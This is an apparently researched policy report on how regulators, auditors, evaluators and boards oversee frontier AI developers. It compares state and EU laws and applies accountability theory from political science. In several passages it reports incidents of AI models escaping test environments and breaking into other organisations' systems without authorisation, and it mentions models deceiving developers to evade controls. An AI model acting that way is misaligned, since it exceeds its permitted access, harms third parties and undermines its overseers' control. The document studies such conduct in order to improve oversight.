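# How overseers of frontier AI developers should use safety information

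## Who oversees frontier AI developers and what they are told

Oversight of frontier AI developers means checking how safely the companies that train the most capable AI models work. Regulators, government testing institutes, auditors, non-profit evaluators and company boards all do some of this checking, and legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written rules for it since 2024. Most of those rules cover what a developer must publish or report, and how fast. They are less detailed about what happens after an overseer learns that a model is unsafe. The European Commission can order the model off the market, while a Californian emergency official who receives the same information can read the report, pass it on and include it in an annual count.

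Researchers and policymakers disagree about how much that difference matters. Some think access and publication are enough for now, while others want overseers who can order changes and halt models. Another proposal, drawn from accident investigation, would separate the people who find out what went wrong from the people who decide what to do about it.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An overseer is any body charged with checking a developer's safety, whether a regulator, a government institute, an outside auditor or evaluator, or a committee of the company's own board. Safety information is evidence of how safely the developer works. It comes in several kinds:

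- test results, such as a measurement of how much a new model would help someone build a biological weapon;
- incident reports, such as Anthropic's account of four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises;
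- risk reports, such as the summaries of danger from a company's own use of its models that California collects every three months;
- audit findings, such as an outside auditor's conclusion that a company departed from its published safety procedures;
- staff warnings, such as those that OpenAI executives reportedly brushed aside months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times investigation that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relates;
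- records of promises kept or broken, such as successive versions of a company's safety policy, from which a reader can see whether it dropped a commitment.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from inside the developer, so what an overseer knows depends heavily on what the developer has to disclose by law or discloses voluntarily.

### Three American state laws

California acted first, when its governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it reserves the heavier duties for "large" developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths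 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces such risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The legislature let each developer choose its own thresholds and its own response to crossing them. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators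 took part.

Developers give the state other information privately. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must review the incident reports and may forward them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request, but the office will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

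The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a developer might not have to report a model that breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists this narrowing to actual harm among the amendments to the bill. Legislators also moved internal-use risk assessments out of public view and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

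Each violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, Public.Law). A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about risk, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The act doesn't give the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services power to order a change to a model, delay its release or withdraw it. A developer that honestly reports a dangerous model and releases it anyway breaks SB 53 only if its own framework ruled out the release. The drafters meant the law mainly to generate evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends this approach.

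New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows much of California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main addition is a dedicated office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Developers must report an incident to this office within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. They may ask for a different schedule for their internal-use risk summaries, but in New York the office has to agree to it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

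The New York act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the act attaches no safety condition to it, so in practice the system is a register rather than a licence. Large developers share the cost of running the office.

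Neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework, as the law firm Akerman points out. New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it over months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then became the first state to mandate outside safety audits when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

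The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that one chamber passed before enactment, a large developer must hire an independent third party with expertise in frontier model safety each year. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published, but it may require the auditor to review them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied,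 describes any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls.

The audit has limited value to the state. The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, mainly the duty to have a framework and follow it, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass. The developer sends the state emergency management agency and the attorney general a redacted copy of the report, so the officials who can punish a violation may see less than the auditor did. An adverse finding also carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general would have to sue over the underlying breach, and the penalties would have the same ceilings as in New York.

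Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for staff to report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. Developers must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

John Bailey compared the three statutes in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) and judged mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The comparison also shows how small the penalties are. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue line, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Penalties can add up across violations, but a single fine would give a developer little reason to delay a release.

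### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of supervising general-purpose models. Since August 2025, every provider of these models has had to keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Office. The act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026.

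The Office's powers build on one another, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them by article. Article 91 allows the Office to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself and to require the access it needs. Article 93 allows it to require corrective measures, up to taking a model off the market, and Article 101 allows it to impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million. The Office can also fine a developer for refusing to supply documents or give access.

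The Office has begun to use the mildest of these powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). He takes them as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

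The Commission has so far used its stronger powers as a warning. On 11 September 2026, after a run of incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have restricted a model or fined a developer under these rules.

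It is uncertain whether the AI Office could act quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office also has to learn of an incident before it can ask about it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The enforcement powers were still days from taking effect, but the reporting duty had already applied for a year.

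### Testing institutes, outside evaluators and boards

Some of the most technically capable overseers have no statutory basis. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping with weapons. Neither has its own legal power to compel access or block a launch, so they depend on agreements with developers, who often give them a model before release.

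The American government as a whole has more power over developers than its testing centre does. By early July 2026 it had lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards, according to a video that accompanies Zimmermann's article. Export controls give the government strong power over a developer, but they belong to trade law, and no federal statute ties them to a test result.

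METR, a non-profit research group in California, is the best-known private evaluator. It measures what models can do on their own and reviews developers' safety claims. It does this by agreement with developers, who decide how much to show. The deepest form of access can involve an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with some or all of an employee's access, on terms that vary by case. The evaluator can report its findings to the company and publish what the agreement allows.

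Company directors can ask for almost any record the company holds, and a board can replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a release. But a safety committee's powers depend on what the board gives it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, relies on these inside and private overseers. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control and audit that the companies agreed to establish:

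1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
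4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

On paper this goes further than California's requirements, because findings must reach someone with a duty to see them fixed. However, they go no higher than the board. According to Mascellino, no regulator receives the auditor's report, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves room for later laws or regulations. The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

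### Access and power side by side

The table shows what each overseer sees and what it is allowed to do about it. The powers listed for New York and Illinois begin in 2027 or 2028.

| Overseer | What it sees | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports within 15 days; periodic summaries of internal-use risk; published frameworks | Review reports, forward them to other officials, publish anonymised totals |
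| California attorney general | Published documents; staff reports; reports from other state bodies | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | Incident reports within 72 hours; internal-use risk summaries; register of developers | Office: make rules, forward reports. Attorney general: sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
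| Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general | Incident reports within 72 hours; internal-use risk summaries; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Agency: penalise registration failures at $1,000 a day. Attorney general: sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside auditors under the Illinois law | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted, from 2028 | Report on compliance and recommend improvements |
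| EU AI Office | Serious-incident reports; documents on demand; access to models for evaluation | Require risk reduction; restrict, withdraw or recall a model; fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share, often before release | Advise government and developers; publish findings |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that developers agree to share, often before release | Advise government and developers; publish findings |
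| Outside evaluators such as METR | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Give an opinion; publish within agreed terms |
| Company boards | Almost any company record they ask for | Block a release; replace executives |

Few American and British bodies outside the developers have both deep access and strong powers. The testing institutes and METR can work with the model itself, and the Illinois auditors will read unredacted documents, but none of them can order a developer to do anything. The state attorneys general can take a developer to court, but they depend largely on its own disclosures, on staff who come forward, or on a redacted audit report.

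The AI Office and company boards are exceptions to this pattern. The AI Office can legally inspect a model and remove it from the market, but is limited by its staff and experience. Directors have the widest access and the most direct control of anyone in the table, but they run the company they are supposed to check. What happens after a bad finding therefore depends on who makes it. The AI Office can require a developer to act on a dangerous capability. An evaluator in London or California that finds the same capability a week before launch can warn the developer and perhaps the public, but the company decides what to do.

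## Accountability in political science: information, questions and consequences

Political scientists have long studied how one body makes another explain its conduct, which they call accountability. Most of them write about ministers, civil servants and public agencies. In everyday politics, "accountability" can mean almost anything good, from openness to efficiency. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a much narrower definition, which many AI researchers now use.

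Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist can be a forum. Transparency alone is not accountability, because a company can publish a document that no forum examines. Control is a wider idea than accountability, because a government that bans a product controls the manufacturer without asking it to explain anything.

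Account-giving usually has three phases. Suppose that AI agents running on a model already on the European market broke out of a test environment and entered another company's servers, much as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, and that the EU AI Office took up the case:

1. **Information.** The developer reports the incident, describes what the agents did and explains why its safeguards failed.
2. **Discussion.** The Office questions that account. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?* The Office could ask who saw the traffic, what they made of it and whether following it up was anyone's job.
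3. **Judgement and consequences.** The Office decides whether the explanation is good enough. It could accept the account, require the developer to reduce the risk, or fine it.

Disclosure laws tend to focus on the information and consequences phases, setting deadlines for reports and penalties for missing them. But a written report covers what its author chose to cover, and an overseer often has to ask to find out what is missing.

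Bovens uses "consequences" broadly, to include fines and vetoes but also a ruined reputation or the discomfort of explaining a failure in front of television cameras. The consequences need not come from the forum. Ombudsmen and audit offices can usually expose mismanagement but cannot order anyone to correct it, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on the responsible minister. Bovens avoided the word "sanctions" partly because it would exclude ombudsmen, who often win redress for people despite having no formal power to punish.

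On this definition, an evaluator such as METR could be a forum even though it cannot order a developer to do anything, because someone else, such as a board or a regulator, might act on its verdict. The obligation to explain is harder to meet. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose this obligation on itself, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit, but the actor must not be free to give whatever account it likes. An evaluator that sees only what the developer decides to show is therefore a borderline case.

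### Whether accountability requires sanctions

In 1999, the political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into two parts, answerability and enforcement. Answerability is officials' duty to tell others what they are doing and to explain it. Enforcement is an overseeing body's capacity to punish officials who violate their duties. Schedler's concept included both, though a particular institution may provide only one.

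Jonathan Fox, in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), calls transparency "opaque" when an institution releases information that does not reveal how it behaves, and "clear" when people can get reliable information about its behaviour. He calls accountability "soft" when an institution has to provide answers, and "hard" when consequences follow as well. A safety framework that describes a developer's intentions in general terms would, on its own, provide opaque transparency, while an auditor's finding that the developer skipped a promised test would provide clear transparency. Accountability would be soft if the auditor could demand an explanation, and hard if a regulator then fined the company.

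Writers disagree about whether the soft version counts as accountability. Bovens thinks the definition must include the possibility of sanctions, because this separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information", but the forum need not impose any. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same view to AI: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." An AI company or system may have far more power than the people it affects, and understanding its motives does not correct that imbalance. A sanction gives the company or system a reason to take part in the process, accept an adverse judgement and change. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, which let any four of 25 elected barons bring a grievance to the king and demand redress. If the king refused, the 25 could use force.

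Mark Philp, by contrast, treats answerability as the core of accountability and sanctions as something separate. In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (Philp, 2009), he argues that theorists often distort the concept to suit their models, and that some combinations of democracy and accountability can seriously damage politics. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron agrees with Philp in *Accountability* (2014). He gives the example of an estate agent, who owes a client an account of the search for a house because the agent is handling the client's affairs, even if the client has no thought of firing anyone. Waldron disagrees with the political scientist James Fearon, who wrote in 1999 that talk of accountability without sanctions blurs it with moral responsibility.

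The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Philp's forum must be able to require an account, and that requirement means little if an actor can ignore it without penalty. Staffan Lindberg, whose position Kun mentions, falls between the two sides. He counts a sanction as part of accountability only if it punishes failing to answer or answering inadequately. California's SB 53 is close to this version, since its fines mainly punish missing or false reports, but it also penalises a large developer that departs from its own safety framework.

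Whether a reform is complete depends on how accountability is defined. If accountability includes sanctions, a law that gives evaluators access to a developer's models is incomplete until someone can act on the findings. If answerability is enough, the same law may be complete, and anyone who wants to add a power to halt models must justify that power and its drawbacks separately. Under either definition, evidence is needed to establish whether having to answer questions makes a company behave more safely.

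AI researchers have inherited the disagreement, often without discussing it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers frequently treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. It describes transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence", a view close to Bovens's. *Accountability of Generative AI* (Nakao, 2025) also concludes that transparency can help accountability but is not enough for it, yet cites a definition by Claudio Novelli and colleagues that rests on answerability. The evidence is thin, since *LAAF* found that researchers argued for most accountability mechanisms but rarely measured their effects.

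### Scoring two overseers on the accountability cube

Debating whether an arrangement has accountability can hide large differences in how much it has. Brandsma and Schillemans (2013) thought scholars knew too little about accountability in practice, and in *The Accountability Cube* they proposed measuring its intensity in three dimensions that correspond to Bovens's phases: how much information the forum gets, how much discussion it has with the actor, and how far it can impose consequences. Each relationship is then a point in a cube, with full accountability at one corner and none at the opposite corner. They tried the method on Dutch and Danish civil servants who contribute to European decisions.

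Three separate scores are useful because one can be high while the others are low, a point that Papadopoulos repeats in *An Interactionist View of Accountability* (2023). Brandsma's *Accounting for input in comitology committees* (2010) found this pattern among Dutch and Danish civil servants who sit on committees that oversee how the European Commission carries out EU law. Their superiors at home could sanction them for what they did there, but seldom processed information about the committees' work or discussed it with them. The superiors had little idea when to use their power, an early example of what scholars call forum drift.

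The same method can compare two overseers of AI developers. One is the embedded evaluator. In September 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. The other is the State of California, with the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general treated as one overseer. The scale and the scores in the table are this report's own, not Brandsma and Schillemans's.

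| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Embedded evaluator | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports that the developer writes | Documents on demand | Direct access to models, records and staff | 3 | 1 |
| Discussion | No set procedure for follow-up questions | Formal questions that the developer must answer | Regular questioning of staff | 3 | 1 |
| Consequences | Advice or publicity | Fines | Orders to change or halt a model | 1 | 2 |

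The evaluator scores 3 for information because someone with an employee's access should be able to see internal test results and talk to the people who produced them. It scores 3 for discussion because someone who works in the building can keep asking questions. It scores low for consequences because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues read the companies' plans, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

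The information California receives consists mostly of summaries and incident reports that developers write themselves. SB 53 sets out no procedure for the Office to question developers about them. The state scores a 2 for consequences because of the attorney general's fines. That score needs some qualification because, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out, California creates no new liability for harm that AI causes.

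The column totals, 7 for the evaluator and 4 for California, mean very little because a high score for information cannot make up for a low one for consequences. If an evaluator found that a model was unusually good at helping people make pathogens, it could explain the danger in detail, but the developer could still release the model. California could fine a developer for concealing the same finding, but its officials might not know enough to suspect concealment.

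Some of the scores are also debatable. The attorney general could question a company during an investigation, which might raise California's discussion score to 2. The evaluator's 3 for information assumes that the companies fully honour their promise, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that exceptions in an access contract can grow until they cover the parts that matter. The largest uncertainty is which bodies count as part of the forum. If the evaluator reported to a board committee that had to act on serious findings, the two together could score 3 on every line. Bovens makes this point about audit offices and parliaments. An overseer's score for consequences therefore depends partly on who else must act on its findings.

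Researchers who study accountability through records face a related problem, because the records often describe only one party. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) uses Bovens's definition to study software that people write with AI agents. Its data came from code repositories, which show what the actor did but contain no forum, so the study could describe only the actor's side. A collection of developers' published safety reports has the same gap, because a reader can count and compare the reports without learning whether any overseer questioned them.

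### What the information is for

Bovens also finds three purposes for accountability in the literature: giving citizens and their representatives control over those who govern, preventing the abuse of power, and helping institutions learn. Bovens wrote about public bodies, but each purpose has a counterpart in the oversight of AI companies. One example of safety information is an audit finding that a developer released a model without running a safety test it had promised.

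Bovens judges accountability as a means of democratic control by whether elected bodies can monitor conduct and get it changed to suit their preferences. A legislature would use the finding to judge whether the law works. It would want to know how many developers skip such tests, and would need an account that a member without technical training could follow. It might respond by making the test compulsory for all developers.

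A body concerned with abuse of power needs a different kind of detail. Bovens asks whether such a body has enough investigative power to uncover wrongdoing and strong enough sanctions to deter it. An attorney general would treat the skipped test as possible evidence of a violation and need to establish who approved the release, what they knew and whether the company misled anyone. The auditor's summary would provide a lead, but the attorney general would rely more on the original emails and approval records.

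Accountability meant to promote learning works if feedback and incentives lead people to reflect on their procedures and improve them. Engineers would want to know why the safety test did not happen. Perhaps it would have taken three weeks and the launch was two weeks away, or the testing software had broken and nobody was responsible for fixing it. Other developers could use that explanation even without knowing which company it came from.

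These uses can interfere with one another. An engineer who expects an explanation to become evidence in a lawsuit has a reason to say less, which would leave investigators with less information about the cause. Bovens warns that an emphasis on catching misconduct can make organisations more procedural and less reflective, and that overly strict democratic control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies". However, he also sees sanctions as an aid to learning, because the possibility of being sanctioned helps motivate people to look for better ways of working.

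An overseer that has not decided what its information is for may collect information that serves no purpose well. Legislators could use California's anonymised incident totals to see whether reports are becoming more common. On their own, the totals would not help a prosecutor bring a case or an engineer decide what to repair. The more detailed reports behind the totals could be more useful for this work, but only if the Office passes them to prosecutors and engineers.

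### Why a private company should have to answer

Much accountability theory starts from the principal-agent model, in which a principal entrusts a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may have different interests. The principal asks for reports, questions them and can dismiss the agent, which helps keep the agent's conduct in line with the principal's wishes. Bovens describes parliamentary democracy as a chain of such relationships. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and each agent answers to whoever delegated the task.

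The model describes the inside of an AI company fairly well, since directors appoint the chief executive and can remove them. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply it much more widely. They argue that society relies on governments, governments on AI laboratories, boards on executives and users on developers, and that in each relationship the decision-makers may know more than the people who depend on them. They add that an independent supervisor would create another such relationship, because the supervisor would depend on the company for information and outsiders would struggle to judge the supervisor's work.

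The differences in knowledge are real, but people can rely on a company without having appointed it. No electorate asked OpenAI or Google to build frontier models on its behalf, and none can vote to replace their executives. In *The Principal-Agent Model, Accountability and Legitimacy*, Brandsma and Adriaensen criticize scholars of the EU for often applying the principal-agent model without discussing its normative basis. That omission matters more with a private developer. The principal-agent model explains why an overseer would want information from the company, but it does not show that the company owes the public an account.

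Bovens's definition survives this objection because a forum need not be a principal. For example, courts and medical disciplinary tribunals judge people they did not appoint or hire. Waldron distinguishes two kinds of accountability on this basis. In agent-accountability, an agent owes a principal an account of everything it does in the principal's name, including its "wisest and most impeccable behaviour". The principal chooses the criteria, and the agent must explain its work in terms the principal can understand. In forensic accountability, a tribunal or something like it assesses a person's conduct against an established standard, whether or not that person was working for anyone.

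A frontier developer's relationship to the state is mostly forensic, meaning that the state, like a tribunal, needs a rule to judge the developer against. This limits what the state can ask, whereas a client can ask an estate agent about anything in the search for a house. California's main rule is that a large developer must follow its own framework, so the company writes much of the standard it is assessed against. An overseer that wants to ask more broadly whether a model is safe enough needs a standard from somewhere else, and a reason why the company should be subject to it.

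One possible reason for developers' duty to answer is that they expose other people to danger. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) proposes a wide forum, which can include people whom a system harms or puts at heightened risk, together with journalists, elected officials and government agencies. This suits catastrophic risks, which would fall on many people who never bought the product or agreed to its terms. Basing the duty on danger also explains why it does not depend on an appointment. But almost everyone then belongs to the forum, and a group that large cannot question a company directly, so some institution has to do it for them. Many ordinary businesses also impose small risks on strangers, so the argument needs a threshold, such as California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

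*The Conscience Fallacy* bases the duty on secrecy instead. A developer that keeps its methods closed would be legally accountable for every reported effect of its model, and would have to show that the model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered its training practices with a public authority would in return receive an assessment against a recognised standard. It is somewhat fair to place the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. But proving that a model did not contribute to a harm could be very hard, even for an innocent company, and the proposal would do less about dangers that have not yet caused harm. The paper accepts that the proposal would slow development.

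Developers can also voluntarily take on the duty to give an account, as the signatories of the White House accord did. Bovens uses the term "horizontal accountability" for arrangements without a hierarchy or formal obligation. Such an arrangement can begin quickly, and it avoids the question of who has the right to demand an account. But the company may be able to narrow its promise when answering becomes inconvenient.

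The argument based on risk seems the strongest of the three for frontier models. It applies to open and closed developers alike, covers harm that has not yet happened and does not depend on the company's consent. However, it only supports having an overseer, and leaves open how much the overseer should see and what it should be able to order. A statute can settle both questions and give the developer a legal duty even if its executives reject the argument.

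Someone inside the company also has to answer the overseer's questions. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, or try to establish what each individual did. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential AI decision to have a named owner and a record, made beforehand, of who challenged it. Such a record would make the discussion phase much easier, because the overseer would know whom to ask. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the record provides only answerability unless the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty.

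In practice, companies and public bodies often dispute that they have a duty to account for their conduct. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) uses Bovens's model to analyse 43 conflicts over AI systems, in which workers, affected people, campaigners and some regulators demanded explanations or changes. The sample consists of well-documented cases selected for variety, so it cannot show how often such demands succeed. The responses included denying responsibility, playing down the harm, avoiding scrutiny and making strategic concessions. Regulators usually have authority over a company, but in some cases they were in nearly as weak a position as the campaigners. For example, European authorities fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI under data protection law, but the company, which had no establishment or assets in the EU, did not comply.

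## The case for access and publication without new powers to intervene

Some researchers and legislators think overseers of frontier AI mainly need better information, and that new powers to change or halt a model can wait or may never be necessary. California's SB 53 is the best-known law based on this view. The argument for it starts from the fact that governments have to decide how to regulate AI before they know how dangerous it is or which safeguards work.

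### The evidence dilemma

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Critics had attacked SB 1047 for creating new liability for harm from AI and for requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Newsom then asked three senior academics for a different approach, and their working group responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

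The group took the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early, with little evidence, may choose measures that turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". But "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared", especially if models' abilities jump suddenly. In 2025, experts looking at the same partial evidence disagreed about when AI-enabled attacks or loss of control might cause large-scale harm. Some thought it was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

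Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents. These policies are worth having even if the danger turns out to be small, since developers will have done only some unnecessary paperwork. If the danger is large, the government will learn of it sooner.

The argument does not require waiting for a disaster. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, forecasts and historical comparisons as evidence, and note that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. One comparison is with tobacco, where the suppression of independent research limited consumers' choices and undermined state policy. They do not suggest that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, but the comparison gives lawmakers a reason to require disclosure, since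 an industry may not volunteer what it knows.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to implementing SB 53, restates the dilemma after a year in which models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. (One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California working group, has since joined Anthropic.) The year's incidents change the argument somewhat, because lawmakers no longer need much more evidence that models can do such things. They still know little about which company practices prevent them, and SB 53's reports could help them learn.

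Under the bargain described in the guide's title, the state trusts developers, who have most of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then verify what the developers claim. SB 53 makes that trust conditional by requiring a large developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot drop a promise without disclosing it. The law does less about verification. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

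### How published information could change what a company does

The fullest account of how disclosure works comes from Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, a study of 18 policies that include financial reporting, nutritional labels and school report cards. They call the mechanism an "action cycle". A chapter of the book, *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, summarises the steps:

1. An organisation discloses facts about its products or practices in a standard form that people can compare.
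2. The people who use the information notice and understand it.
3. They take it into account in their ordinary choices.
4. The organisation notices that their choices have changed, and alters its products or practices to reduce the risk.

Shoppers, for example, read nutritional labels and buy healthier food, and manufacturers change their recipes to keep their customers, although no official has ordered them to. This cycle can fail at any step. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil set up, information has to be understandable, help users achieve their own goals and fit the way they already make decisions. Managers must also be able to tell why users have changed their behaviour, and have a reason to care.

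A frontier developer's information has many possible users. Suppose that an auditor publishes a finding that one company's safeguards against cyberattacks are easy to get around. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how customers, insurers, investors and courts might use such findings. Legislators and the company's own staff could use them too:

- Customers, such as a bank choosing between two models, could buy the one with the better audit. A shared audit would especially help buyers who have no AI safety experts of their own.
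- Insurers could charge the developer more or refuse to cover it. Some already exclude harm from AI because they cannot estimate the risk.
- Investors could demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere.
- Courts could treat the audit as evidence of whether the developer, or a business that used its model, took reasonable care.
- Legislators could compare findings across companies and make a safeguard compulsory if several developers lacked it.
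- Staff could compare the company's public claims with what they see at work. SB 53 protects employees who handle the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities.

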